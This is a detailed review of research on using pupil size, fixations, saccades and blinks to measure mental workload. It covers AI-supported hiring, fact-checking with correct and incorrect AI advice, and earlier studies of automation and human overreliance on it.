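Light affects pupil size more than workload does. Pfleging, Fekety and colleagues (2016), in *A Model Relating Pupil Diameter to Mental Workload and Lighting Conditions*, measured both effects in an experiment with usable data from 20 people. Participants heard a series of digits and repeated either the latest digit, the one before it or the one two before it. Participants only had to listen and look at a small cross, so the researchers could change the light without changing the task. Three of the six lighting conditions differed in the number of lamps, and the other three differed in the brightness of a large grey screen. The average pupil diameters with the grey screen were as follows.

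| Screen brightness, relative to white | Latest digit | One before | Two before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.719 mm | 3.947 mm | 4.100 mm |
| 50% | 3.086 mm | 3.203 mm | 3.318 mm |
| 75% | 2.903 mm | 3.010 mm | 3.099 mm |

At each level of brightness, pupils widened as the memory task became harder. But when screen brightness rose from 50 to 75 percent, they narrowed by 0.18 to 0.22 millimetres with no change in the task. That is more than the 0.14 millimetre difference in pupil size between the recruiter's unaided and AI-supported screening. If the AI tool adds white panels with summaries and scores, the extra light could account for the whole difference.

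A second baseline would reveal this. Suppose the recruiter also looks at the AI tool's screen without working, and her pupil is 3.36 millimetres wide. Her pupil response with AI support is then 3.64 − 3.36 = 0.28 millimetres, the same as without support.

Researchers can also keep the room lighting constant and give both screens the same average brightness. These precautions are incomplete because pupil size also depends on which part of the screen a person looks at. When a recruiter looks from a dark menu to a white résumé, more light enters her eyes even if the screen hasn't changed. Marquart and de Winter discuss an idea from the 1970s for correcting pupil size for the brightness of the spot a person is looking at. This has become more practical now that trackers record gaze and pupil size together.

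Pfleging and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by treating pupil size as a sum:

pupil diameter = part due to light + part due to the task

For each person and lighting condition, the researchers subtracted the person's average pupil diameter across the three tasks. The remaining differences identified the correct task about 75 percent of the time in people whose data they had not used to set the thresholds, compared with a third of the time for guessing. To use this method at work, however, an employer would need to record every recruiter doing tasks of known difficulty under every kind of lighting.

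The effects of light and mental workload on pupil size also do not simply add up. The hardest memory task widened pupils by 0.38 millimetres more than the easiest on the darkest screen, but by only 0.20 millimetres more on the brightest. The difference remains in percentage terms, with pupils widening by about 10 percent on the darkest screen and 7 percent on the brightest. An AI tool with a brighter screen could therefore make a recruiter's pupils smaller at rest and also make them widen less in response to the same amount of thinking.

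### Emotion, fatigue and reading

Pupils can also widen with emotion. *Studying Pupil-Size Changes as a Function of Task Demands and Emotional Content* (2024) tested this in a situation similar to a job interview. Psychology students at the University of Vienna conducted a clinical interview by video call with a woman who, unknown to them, was working for the researchers. Some students only had to follow what she said, while others also had to judge whether her facial expressions matched her words. Her answers were either neutral, for example that her mother had been in quarantine, or negative, for example that her mother had died. Pupil size distinguished the harder task from the easier one, but less well when the answers were negative.

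The experiment took its baseline from earlier interview questions, to which everyone heard the same answers. This is better than using a blank screen because even an easy conversation involves some emotion. But nine students per group are too few to show precisely how much emotion weakens the measurement. Researchers who study hiring could balance the emotional content of the applications in each condition, but not the recruiter's feelings about the tool. For example, irritation at a bad recommendation might widen her pupils even if she dismissed it without much thought.

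The effects of fatigue are less consistent. *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, a meta-analysis, includes one study in which pupils were narrower after tiring mental work and another that found no difference. Having half the recruiters start with the AI tool spreads the fatigue evenly across the two conditions, and testing on separate days reduces it. Neither precaution helps if one tool is more tiring to use, because pupils could become narrower with that tool and a researcher might mistake this for a lower workload.

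Measuring pupil size is a particular problem in résumé studies because reading moves the eyes down the page. Pomplun and Sunkara, in *Pupil Dilation as an Indicator of Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction*, named distortion of pupil-size data as one of two main reasons why usability researchers rarely analysed it. In one set-up that Mathôt and colleagues describe, looking down increased the recorded pupil size by 10 percent, although the pupil had not changed. That is as large as the biggest real change in Kahneman and Beatty's memory experiment. A recruiter who reads a three-line summary at the top of the screen instead of two pages of text could appear to have narrower pupils only because she looks down less.

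Mathôt and colleagues think it is best to compare conditions in which the eyes move in the same way. They cite a study that compared reading sentences with looking through the same sentences with every letter replaced by a z. Matching eye movements is hard with AI support, which is often meant to change what people read. Researchers could compare only the moments when recruiters look at something that appears in both versions, such as the job requirements, but they would miss the workload of reading everything else. The alternative is to calculate the distortion from the positions of the eye, camera and screen. This worked very well in tests with artificial pupils of known size, but it requires careful measurement and does not correct for the effect of light.

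### Variability, fixations, saccades and blinks

Some researchers analyse how much the pupil's size varies instead of its average size. If a person keeps meeting new difficulties, their pupils should make repeated small responses, which increase the standard deviation. A mixture of easy and hard résumés would also increase it, as would a screen that alternates between light and dark. The Index of Cognitive Activity, which Marshall patented, is meant to exclude the effect of changing light by picking out rapid fluctuations that differ from the slower reaction to light. Its exact method is proprietary, so other researchers developed an open alternative, the Index of Pupillary Activity. Hooge and colleagues cite a comparison with 55 people and four tasks in which the two indices had similar distributions, but that does not establish that either index measures workload. Marquart and de Winter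 also tested how fast the pupil widened or narrowed. This speed was much less sensitive than the change in size, with an effect size of at most 0.99 between easy and hard problems.

Fixations can become longer or shorter as workload rises. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues that separated perceptual from cognitive load, people made fewer, longer fixations when they had to reason more, and more frequent, shorter ones when they had more to look at. An AI dashboard that removes some reasoning and adds some clutter should therefore shorten fixations in both ways, although removing reasoning reduces workload and adding clutter increases it.

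Findings in more complex tasks are hard to reconcile. Bend and colleagues recorded 50 people in a driving simulator and found that fixations were about 12 milliseconds longer on more complex stretches of road. Yet the drivers whose workload ratings rose the most tended to have smaller increases in fixation duration, or decreases. The researchers suggest that fixations reflected the reasoning in the task while the ratings reflected its visual demands. This is plausible, but an explanation that can fit a change in either direction after the fact is of little help in predicting the next result. *Characterizing alterations in attention networks under high mental workload* predicts more fixations under high workload in its background section but reports a decrease in its results.

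The number of fixations also depends on how much there is to read. At three fixations a second, a recruiter makes 360 in two minutes with a résumé but 90 in half a minute with a summary, even if she thinks equally hard in both. Dividing by the time gives a fairer comparison, but the resulting rate tends to fall as fixations get longer. In the driving study, changes in the rate and duration of fixations had a correlation of −0.89, so effects on both are not two independent signs of workload.

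The evidence on saccade speed is contradictory. A review that Hooge and colleagues summarise found slower saccades under higher load, mostly in aviation, but *Monitoring Construction Workers' Mental Workload Due to Heat Exposure* cites research in which faster saccades indicated a harder task. Longer saccades are faster, so moving the AI's score from beside the résumé to the far side of the screen could raise the average speed without changing the recruiter's mental workload. Pupil size also distorts the measurement. Trackers that use the pupil to find the gaze record higher peak speeds when the pupil is of medium size than when it is very wide or narrow, so Hooge and colleagues advise against using saccade speed to measure workload.

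People blink about 12 times a minute. They tend to blink less during demanding visual tasks, when closing their eyes would make them miss something, and more when their attention turns inwards. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews experiments in which people blinked less as visual tasks became harder. In one of the tasks, those who blinked less reported a higher workload. In the multiplication experiment, blink rates did not differ significantly between the levels of difficulty, and participants tended to blink just after a number had disappeared, when there was nothing to see. A recruiter may therefore blink less with an AI tool because there is more to look at, even if there is no more to think about.

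Counting blinks is unreliable with some equipment. Dutka, Koles and Hercegfi (2026), in *An Experiment to Explore the Sensitivity of Measuring Mental Effort*, recorded 48 people playing Tetris at four speeds. They counted a blink whenever the tracker lost the pupil for roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. Blink rates showed no clear trend across the speeds. They were higher and more scattered in poorer recordings, so some of the counted blinks were probably just lost data.

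### Which measures hold up at work

Pupil size was a better measure of workload in the Tetris study, but it had clear limits. Missing data reduced the main comparison to 28 recordings. Pupils were narrowest at rest and widest at the fastest speed, but the second and third speeds did not differ significantly. Everyone also played the levels in order of difficulty, so the effect of speed cannot be separated from the effect of time. The researchers then trained neural networks to distinguish playing from resting. The networks correctly classified more than 98 percent of the playing but only about 67 percent of the resting. They could not reliably distinguish between the higher levels of difficulty. Comparing two AI tools would depend more on distinguishing levels of difficulty than on distinguishing work from rest.

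In more realistic work, the effects on pupil size can be very small. Navia and colleagues had 24 novices control simulated air traffic for 16 minutes at a time, with either six or twelve aircraft on the screen. Average pupil diameter was 3.41 millimetres with six aircraft and 3.44 with twelve. The difference was statistically significant, but it was measured in a windowless room with constant light. In an ordinary office, a cloud or a white web page could easily change pupil diameter by more than 0.03 millimetres. Making the airspace more complex raised people's workload ratings but had no measurable effect on their pupils. Blink rate was more sensitive. It fell with more aircraft and at the highest complexity.

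*Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) covers 35 studies of people doing their real jobs or something close to them, and summarizes the results for higher workload.

| Work | Pupil | Fixations |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Wider | Not given |
| Manufacturing and logistics | Wider | Not given |
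| Industrial workplaces | Wider | Less frequent |
| Surgery | Wider in one study, no significant result in another | Fewer and longer |
| Driving a forklift in a warehouse | Changed between activities | More and longer |
| Construction | Not given | More frequent and longer |

Pupils widened in most settings where researchers measured them, while the number of fixations rose in some jobs and fell in others. Pupil size is therefore the most promising eye measure for work outside the laboratory, provided researchers control the light. Bend and colleagues could not control the light and had no baseline from before the drive, so they left pupil size out of their main analysis. Saccade speed has the weakest evidence, but fixation duration and blink rate may still be useful for comparing versions of one task with similar visual demands.

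None of the office studies in the review by Diarra and colleagues used eye tracking; they relied on measures such as heart activity, brain activity and saliva samples. An office is easier to control than a building site, but the evidence that pupils widen at work comes mainly from jobs that have little in common with reading applications.

### What eye tracking adds to a questionnaire

Eye tracking is most useful for showing how a person used the evidence. Navia and colleagues analysed two situations in which simulated aircraft were on course to come too close together. In the simpler one, people who failed to keep the aircraft apart had spent less time looking at them. In the more complex one, those who failed had looked for longer but did not intervene enough. The first group had apparently missed the problem, while the second had seen it but not worked out what to do, a difference that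 a workload rating could not have shown.

The same distinction matters in hiring. A recruiter who accepts a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the candidate's employment dates, or she may have looked at them several times and misjudged them. A log of opened documents would be identical in both cases, but an eye tracker can show the difference. It can also show whether she looked at the AI's score before or after the résumé and, under controlled light, when in the afternoon her pupils responded most. She is unlikely to remember either accurately.

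A questionnaire is better than eye tracking for finding out what the work was like for a recruiter. Wide pupils could come from difficult reasoning, time pressure or annoyance with the software, whereas recruiters rate each of these separately on the NASA-TLX. The questionnaire also works in any light and with any screen layout, and it costs almost nothing to give to a hundred recruiters. Recruiters' own ratings are more direct evidence of whether an AI tool makes the job feel less demanding, but they cannot show whether anyone looked at the résumés.

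## Eye-tracking experiments that compare levels of AI support

In 2013 Ricardo Buettner, an information-systems researcher, used eye tracking to test whether more AI support lowers mental workload. In a laboratory set up like a workplace, participants used two systems with similar screens but very different levels of AI support. Buettner found significant differences in participants' eye measurements between the two systems and concluded that more support leads to a lower workload.

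The four measures were average pupil diameter, variation in pupil diameter, number of fixations and saccade speed. Buettner took each measure from both eyes, but this adds little evidence because a person's eyes normally move together and their pupils respond together. Average pupil diameter is the most promising of the four under constant light, and saccade speed is the weakest. Buettner gives no figures in the abstract, so the conclusion could rest mainly on the pupil measures or mainly on the less reliable ones.

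The abstract also omits the number of participants, their task and their occupation. Buettner calls them only "probands", meaning test subjects. Since they may not have been recruiters, the experiment cannot count as evidence about how experienced recruiters respond to AI.

The task may have resembled the one in a companion study, *User Acceptance in Different Electronic Negotiation Systems* (Buettner, Daxenberger and Woesle, 2013), for which the researchers built three prototypes for allocating temporary jobs. The first was a pure auction. The second let the parties exchange arguments in a semi-structured form, and the third in a structured form. For example, a worker might accept lower pay because the workplace is close to home. The researchers tested all three with the same tasks in the same laboratory setting, but they measured user acceptance, not workload.

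If Buettner used some of these prototypes in the workload experiment, the participants were working on a job-market problem, but they may not have been recruiters, since temporary workers would use such a system too. Negotiating also involves responding to another party's offers, whereas a recruiter screening 100 résumés mostly reads and compares.

### Automated arguments and added chat

*A User's Cognitive Workload Perspective in Negotiation Support Systems* (Buettner, 2016) compared three negotiation systems: a standard one, one with an added chat function, and one that generated all of the user's arguments automatically. Buettner again inferred workload from pupil responses and eye movements. Compared with the standard system, workload was significantly lower with automated arguments and significantly higher with the chat function.

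Buettner concluded that a higher level of assistance lowers workload. Both results can be explained more simply by the tasks each system removed or added, whether or not the software is intelligent. Software that produces the arguments saves people from having to think of them, while a chat window gives them more messages to read and write.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a third group a menu of arguments that a person had written in advance. If workload fell as much with the menu as with the automated system, the benefit would come from not having to compose arguments. The difference matters for predicting the effects of other AI tools, because many of them remove less work than they appear to. A recruiter who has to verify a recommendation to reject a candidate must still read the résumé. Automated arguments may need less checking, particularly in a laboratory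 negotiation where the deal has no lasting consequences.

The chat result is relevant to newer hiring tools that recruiters operate by conversation. It suggests that an extra communication channel increases mental workload. However, Buettner's chat function was presumably for talking to the other negotiator, so it is not a test of an AI assistant.

*Negotiator Performance Using Computerized Negotiation Support Systems* (Garloch, 1997) reports an experiment that compared three ways of presenting a negotiation on a computer to people who did the negotiating themselves. The first showed the issues and options as text and numbers, the second added help with calculations, and the third presented them graphically so negotiators could compare solutions by eye.

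Garloch uses the sale of a house to show why such a task is difficult. The sellers want $90,000 and 90 days to move out, while the buyers want to pay $76,000 and move in after 30 days. Meeting halfway gives a price of $83,000 and a move after 60 days. If the sellers care most about the price and the buyers about the date, both sides do better with $90,000 and 30 days. To find that trade, each negotiator has to consider several issues at once and work out what matters to the other side. Garloch expected the graphical display to make this easier.

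The graphical display did not lower workload as measured by heart rate or the NASA-TLX. When Garloch analysed women and men separately, women blinked more with the graphical display, which may indicate a lower workload. This is weak evidence, because three measures and two sexes allow six comparisons, and if the displays had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶, assuming independent comparisons). A graphical display also changes what people look at, which can affect blinking even if workload stays the same.

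Garloch's results fit the idea that workload falls when software takes over a step, since people using the graphical display still had to find and negotiate the trade themselves. But Garloch attributes the missing effects to limitations of the method, and the experiment may have been too insensitive to detect a real benefit. It does not refute Buettner, who tested different software with different measures, but it does show that support designed to reduce workload can fail to reduce it measurably.

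### Other explanations for Buettner's results

The 2013 experiment sensibly used similar screens, because a brighter screen narrows the pupil, but this does not remove the problem entirely. A system that writes arguments shows finished text where another might show an empty box, so people look at different things even if the colours and layout are the same. Reading a paragraph also involves different eye movements from typing one, and looking down at the keyboard can interrupt the recording.

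The way a screen presents information can affect eye-based measures even without AI. In *How product decision characteristics interact to influence cognitive load*, 23 participants made product decisions that differed in the number of options, the format of the values, the display format and the sorting of the information. These four features interacted in their effect on eye-tracked workload, though the exact pattern is uncertain because the sample was small. Hiring software changes some of the same features, since filters reduce the number of candidates and rankings sort them. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would need to compare its ranking with a list sorted by, for example, years of experience, in the same layout.

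Time on task is another possible explanation. If automated arguments shorten the negotiation, the number of fixations falls even when every minute is equally demanding, so Buettner's result would be more convincing if it were given as fixations per minute. A longer session with the standard system would also allow more time for fatigue and drift in pupil size.

The 2016 abstract describes "promising results from an initial experiment" but does not give the sample size. If the sample was small, the true effect may be smaller than the measured one, because small experiments reach statistical significance mainly when chance exaggerates the difference.

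A second problem is that the 2013 experiment used only one system with high AI support and one with low support. If the high-support system also had clearer labels or responded faster, that difference would affect everyone who used it, and adding participants would only make the estimate of the combined effect more precise. Testing several systems at each level would allow a stronger conclusion about AI support in general. Buettner's second experiment helps a little by adding other systems, but it is not an independent replication because the same researcher ran both experiments with similar methods.

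Neither abstract reports a measure of decision quality. Researchers can measure it in negotiation experiments by giving each participant points for every possible deal and comparing the results. Garloch assessed the outcomes for both negotiators. Without such a measure, a lower workload could mean that the system found a good trade or that the user accepted a poor one. In the house sale, software that made it easy to settle on $83,000 and 60 days might reduce thinking but leave both sides worse off.

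### Fact-checking with correct and incorrect advice

*Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 54 people judged whether factual claims were true or false. The researchers collected workload ratings, tracked eye movements and recorded whether each judgement was right. Each person saw 12 claims with supporting evidence: four without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers created the incorrect advice by reversing the recommendation, and kept its length and format comparable to the correct advice. The order of the conditions varied between people.

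After each claim, participants rated their workload and their confidence on seven-point scales.

| | No AI | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Workload was significantly lower with correct advice than without AI (p = 0.010) or with incorrect advice (p = 0.040). Average workload with incorrect advice was 0.18 points lower than without AI, about half the reduction with correct advice. This difference was not significant (p = 0.200), so incorrect advice may have reduced mental work, but the experiment did not establish that it did.

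The system always recommended an answer in both AI conditions, so the level of support was the same and only the correctness of the advice differed. If the two conditions had been combined, the average workload would have been about 3.28. That result would have shown that AI support lowers workload, but not that the size of the benefit depended on whether the advice was right.

Advice made people more confident whether or not it was correct, but had no significant effect on the accuracy of their decisions. Confidence rose by 0.71 points with correct advice and 0.57 points with incorrect advice. Half of the advice was wrong, which is no better than guessing on a true-or-false question. An employer who judges a tool by how confident recruiters feel could therefore overrate one that doesn't improve their decisions.

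The accuracy results also suggest that participants did not follow the advice blindly. If they had, they would have been right whenever the advice was correct and wrong whenever it was incorrect. They had the evidence on the screen, and a check after each AI trial indicated that they could generally tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The lower workload with correct advice therefore seems to be a real but modest saving in effort here. Recruiters have less evidence to check advice against, because a résumé does not establish whether someone will be good at a job.

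Sun and colleagues divided the screen into three areas: the claim with its evidence, the advice, and the rating questions. Without AI, people made more and longer fixations on the evidence and the questions, and their pupils were larger when they looked at them. With correct advice, they made fewer fixations and saccades in both areas. When the advice was incorrect, they went back to the evidence more than when it was correct, and they took longest to turn to the rating questions. They seem to have been checking the advice, reading further when it did not fit what they had read.

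For correct advice, both the ratings and the eye measurements support Buettner's conclusion. This is the best support for it among these experiments, because people both rated the work as easier and looked less at the evidence. But some of the missing fixations may have moved to the advice panel, which was absent in the condition without AI. The panel could also have changed the light reaching the eye. The researchers mention neither a pupil baseline nor matched screen brightness in their description of the analysis, so the pupil difference is harder to interpret than the ratings.

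In the experiment, the workload difference between no AI and correct advice had an effect size of 0.35. If this is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, as is usual, a study in which everyone tries both conditions would need about 66 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Eye measures could be more sensitive than ratings, but a large effect in a small study could still come from differences in brightness or time on task.

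### Why the same gaze can mean different things

Researchers who use eye measurements to compare workload assume that a given measurement means much the same in every condition. AI support can make that assumption false by changing how people do the task. Without AI, a recruiter may look at a résumé for a long time because the candidate is hard to judge. With a recommendation, she may look for a long time because she has spotted a disagreement, or only briefly because she trusts the system.

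Estimating workload from résumé fixations alone could mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that, without AI, a recruiter makes 40 fixations on a résumé when she rates her workload as 3 out of 7, and 50 when she rates it as 4. With AI, she makes 40 fixations on a résumé and 15 on the recommendation, and rates her workload as 4 because the two conflict. Someone who used her ratings without AI to interpret the 40 résumé fixations would estimate a workload of 3 and report a reduction that she did not experience.

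Sun and colleagues tested how well computer models could infer workload from gaze and pupil data. They trained the models on all participants but one, tested them on that person, and repeated this for every participant. The models predicted only whether a workload rating was high or low. The best models were right about 66 percent of the time when using eye data alone.

The models' performance varied between conditions. It can be measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen high-workload trial than to a randomly chosen low-workload one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models trained separately for each condition reached a best AUC of 0.68 without AI, 0.63 with incorrect advice and 0.60 with correct advice. Eye movements thus seemed to carry the least information about workload in the correct-advice condition,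 where the AI was most helpful.

The researchers conclude that the relationship between eye measurements and mental states changes with the AI condition. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Each model trained on a single condition had only about a third of the data, which alone could make it perform worse. For workload, most models did best when trained on all conditions together, which fits poorly with the idea that each condition needs its own interpretation. A more direct test would be to train a model on work without AI and apply it to work with AI. If it systematically underestimated people's ratings, there would be strong reason to doubt comparisons that rely on eye data alone.

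Eye data predicted whether a person's decision was correct only moderately better than guessing, with a highest AUC of 0.62. The researchers conclude that eye tracking predicts this fairly reliably, and most of their models were right about 79 percent of the time. But participants were correct in about 79 percent of trials, so a model that always predicted "correct" without eye data would do just as well. An employer could not use the eye-tracking models to catch recruiters' wrong decisions.

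Background information about participants predicted workload about as well as eye tracking did. Models that used only demographics, knowledge and experience of AI, and tendency to trust technology were right up to 68 percent of the time. Adding eye data to this information raised one model's accuracy from 64 to 73 percent. Two people with the same eye movements may therefore report different workloads, partly because they differ in their experience with AI or in how they use rating scales. Comparing the same person across levels of support reduces this problem, but it does not account for changes in strategy that the AI may cause.

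These findings weaken Buettner's inference that fewer fixations and smaller pupils meant a lower workload, although it may well be correct. To establish it, Buettner would have needed workload ratings or another independent measure of workload in each condition, and evidence that the eye measures tracked workload with both systems. Sun and colleagues had such ratings, although they used a short scale instead of the NASA-TLX to avoid tiring participants. Their sample was also narrow, since 48 of the 54 participants were women and two-thirds were aged 18 to 24.

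### Augmented-reality instructions from a language model

Trust can also change how people look at the evidence. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, describes two studies in which participants worked through tasks on an experimental juice mixer. They used augmented reality, in which a display adds instructions to the user's view of the real world. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generated the guidance.

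In the first study, 36 participants used augmented reality, half of them with guidance from a language model. The guidance was highly accurate. Participants' workload fell as they went through the tasks, and their trust in AI remained moderate and stable. Those with a higher workload tended to trust AI less, particularly in the group with the language model.

The fall in workload over successive tasks could come from practice. The link between workload and trust is harder to interpret because the study cannot separate two explanations. People who distrust the guidance may check it more and so have more to think about, or people who find the work hard may blame the system and trust its advice less.

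In the second study, with 18 participants, the language model gave some wrong instructions. Participants could have checked the chat against another source of instructions. Trust fell after the early errors and then stabilised. People who trusted the AI more over-relied on it more often and performed worse, and their eye movements showed less checking.

People may fixate on the evidence less often because they trust the AI rather than because the task is easier. Rejc also measured performance and could therefore tell when the skipped checks mattered.

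The sample is too small to show how strong the relationship is. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, and an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.78. The researcher also did not assign people to high or low trust, so less skilled participants might have trusted the system more because they had no better option, and performed worse because they lacked skill. Even so, the direction of the result gives some reason to doubt that less looking is a benefit in itself.

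### The planned "Neural Recruiter" experiment

"The Neural Recruiter", a research proposal by Schulz, Banh and Strobel in *Proceedings NeuroIS Retreat 2026* (Davis, Riedl and colleagues, 2026), proposes an experiment that would use eye tracking during a hiring decision. The participants will be students rather than recruiters. They will choose between two similarly suitable applicants for a job as a student assistant, a decision they can understand without professional training.

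Each participant will make six decisions, two in each of three conditions:

- No AI support.
- A confident AI assistant that recommends a candidate in firm language, for example by telling the participant what she should do.
- A questioning AI assistant that also recommends a candidate, but emphasises uncertainty and asks the participant to reflect and justify the choice.

The order of the conditions will be random. Participants will have up to five minutes per decision and will see both candidates and the job description on one page. In the AI conditions, the page will also have a chat area with an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers calculated that they need at least 42 people and plan to recruit 50.

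Schulz and colleagues will record brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They will use theta, a slow rhythm near the front of the head, as a sign of cognitive control, which includes noticing conflicts and resisting automatic responses. They will use alpha, another rhythm, recorded at the back of the head, as a measure of attention. They will also use eye tracking to measure how long people look at the candidates and the AI's output, how often they switch between them, and whether they return to the candidates after reading the advice.

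The eye tracker will also help the researchers interpret the brain recordings. They can separate the signals recorded while someone reads an application from those recorded while she reads a recommendation. They could then see whether the AI makes the candidates easier to assess or merely adds a demanding text. An average over the whole decision would combine these effects.

Other measures include decision time, chat logs, agreement with the recommendation and participants' ratings of how difficult the decision was. The proposal includes neither pupil size nor the NASA-TLX, so the experiment will test Buettner's idea without repeating the original measurement.

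The researchers predict that the questioning assistant will produce more cognitive control and engagement than the confident one. They expect people to rely more on the system with AI support than without it, and more on the confident assistant than on the questioning one. They also predict that people who show more cognitive control will rely less on the AI, and that people who rely on it more will feel less accountable for the decision. The last of the six hypotheses is that reliance will explain how the assistant's presence and style affect how accountable people feel.

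None of these hypotheses directly predicts whether workload will be lower with AI than without it, but the data should allow that comparison.

| Result compared with no AI | What it would mean for Buettner's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Theta and reported difficulty fall with both assistants, while people examine the candidates as carefully as before | Support, in a hiring task |
| Both measures fall with the confident assistant but rise with the questioning one | Evidence against a general rule, because both assistants recommend a candidate |
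| Both measures rise with both assistants | Evidence against it |
| Both measures fall, and people look less at the candidates and follow most recommendations | Support for lower workload, but possibly because people put in less effort |

The second result would be the most informative. Both assistants recommend a candidate and explain why, so their level of support is similar, but one encourages the user to agree and the other prompts more thought. If one raised workload and the other lowered it, the amount of AI support alone would be a poor guide to workload, and designers would also have to consider what the assistant asks the user to do.

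Theta alone does not fully measure workload. A study of a driving game in the same *Proceedings* tracked blood oxygen in the brain instead. As the game became harder, players rated their workload higher, and activity rose in one frontal region but fell in another. Researchers therefore need to check a change in one brain signal against other measures, such as the difficulty ratings that the Neural Recruiter experiment will collect.

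The planned comparison also has some of the problems of earlier experiments. The chat area adds material to the page, but the five-minute limit stays the same, so people with AI may feel more hurried. If they look at the candidates for a smaller share of the time, this may only be because they also have to read the advice. The total time they spend viewing the applications and how often they return to them would be better evidence of whether they stopped checking.

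Agreement with the AI will also be difficult to interpret. When two candidates are equally suitable, someone who ignores the recommendation will still agree with it about half the time. Two decisions per condition are weak evidence about an individual, although the average over 50 people could show a tendency. The researchers could find out whether the recommendation changed people's choices by comparing how often participants choose the recommended candidate with and without AI support.

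The experiment has no right answer, so participants cannot defer to an obviously better candidate. This makes it useful for studying responsibility, but it also means that researchers cannot tell whether someone accepted bad advice. Agreeing quickly with the AI may save a participant a pointless comparison between two good applicants, but it would be a mistake if one applicant lacked a required qualification and the AI had missed it.

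The proposal contains no results. The researchers planned to collect the first data in a pre-study and discuss them at the retreat in Vienna in June 2026.

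## Experiments outside hiring: when automation lowers workload and when it moves it

Researchers have long tested how automation affects pilots, drivers and people who supervise industrial plants. Many of their experiments compare several levels of support, and some include an automation failure, so they can show both the benefits of working automation and the losses when it stops.

### What theory predicts

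The simplest prediction is that automation frees mental capacity for other tasks by taking over some of the thinking. This is almost true by definition, provided that setting up and supervising the automation takes less thought than the work it replaces. For example, a recruiter whose software finds every applicant's qualifications could use the freed capacity to compare the strongest candidates.

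Bainbridge (1983) was less optimistic. In *Ironies of Automation*, she argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", mostly monitoring the system and taking over when something goes wrong. Automation can make these tasks harder by removing the easy work that kept people practised and informed. Bainbridge describes control-room operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who only watches an automated plant has less of this knowledge but may still have to act in an emergency. Similarly, a recruiter who has read 70 ordinary applications knows what an ordinary application for the post looks like. If software rejects those 70 before she sees them, she has less to compare the 30 difficult ones to.

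Employers often install a system because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge thought that person could only judge whether the decisions looked acceptable. She also doubted that procedures could force people to pay attention, since operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A recruiter could likewise tick a box marked "I have reviewed this candidate" without paying attention.

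Bainbridge's paper argues from examples, some of which are experiments. In one, by Ephrath, performance was worse with computer support because operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, people did better without an autopilot when they had only one thing to control, but better with the autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge concluded that support is most useful when workload is high. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found the same problems, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

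Young and Stanton (2002) proposed in their malleable attentional resources theory that people's attentional capacity shrinks when a task becomes too easy. Suppose that screening a résumé takes 60 units of a recruiter's attention and she has 100 available, so her workload, the ratio of the two, is 0.6. AI support then halves the requirement to 30. If her capacity stays at 100, her workload falls to 0.3. If her capacity shrinks to 50, her workload is still 0.6, and she can no longer manage a difficult résumé that requires 60 units, as she could have before.

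This would explain why people sometimes do badly at undemanding work. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, add that too little workload can harm performance at least as much as too much, so reducing a workload that was already manageable may not help. But capacity cannot be observed directly. A recruiter whose attention has shrunk and one who has stopped trying would both miss things, and both might respond slowly to a second task.

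### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) tested these ideas by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. In their scheme, the degree of automation rises when a system does more within a stage, such as analysing information, or when it also takes on a later stage, such as choosing an action. Most participants were students, and only three experiments used experts.

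Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by each outcome, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. For example, if an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and workload is significantly lower with the highest degree than with the other two, which do not differ significantly, tau is −0.82. Tau is the same whether the drop in workload is large or barely noticeable, so the averages below show how consistent the effects were, not how big.

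| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

People and machines together did better with more automation, as long as the machine worked. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation tended to do worse. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

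The evidence on workload is weaker than the evidence on performance. More automation went with lower workload ratings in six experiments, higher ratings in two, and no difference in four. The published p-value for the average is 0.056, but the published test statistic (t = −1.28, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11. Second-task performance, which should improve when people have capacity to spare, improved in three experiments and did not change in the other five. The number of tasks people had to do at once did not seem to explain the differences. Automation therefore seems to free some capacity in some tasks, but the meta-analysis does not show that more automation generally reduces mental work.

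"Awareness of the situation" means knowing what is going on, such as how high the aircraft is flying or which mode the autopilot is in. Researchers measured it in some experiments by questioning participants, and in others they inferred a loss of awareness from mistakes, such as following advice without noticing it was wrong. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

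### From analysing information to selecting an action

Six of the 18 experiments compared a system that only helped people understand the situation with one that also selected an action. In these six, the average correlation between automation and performance rose to 0.68 while the system worked. After a breakdown, it was −0.90, much worse than the −0.34 average for all the experiments that tested a breakdown.

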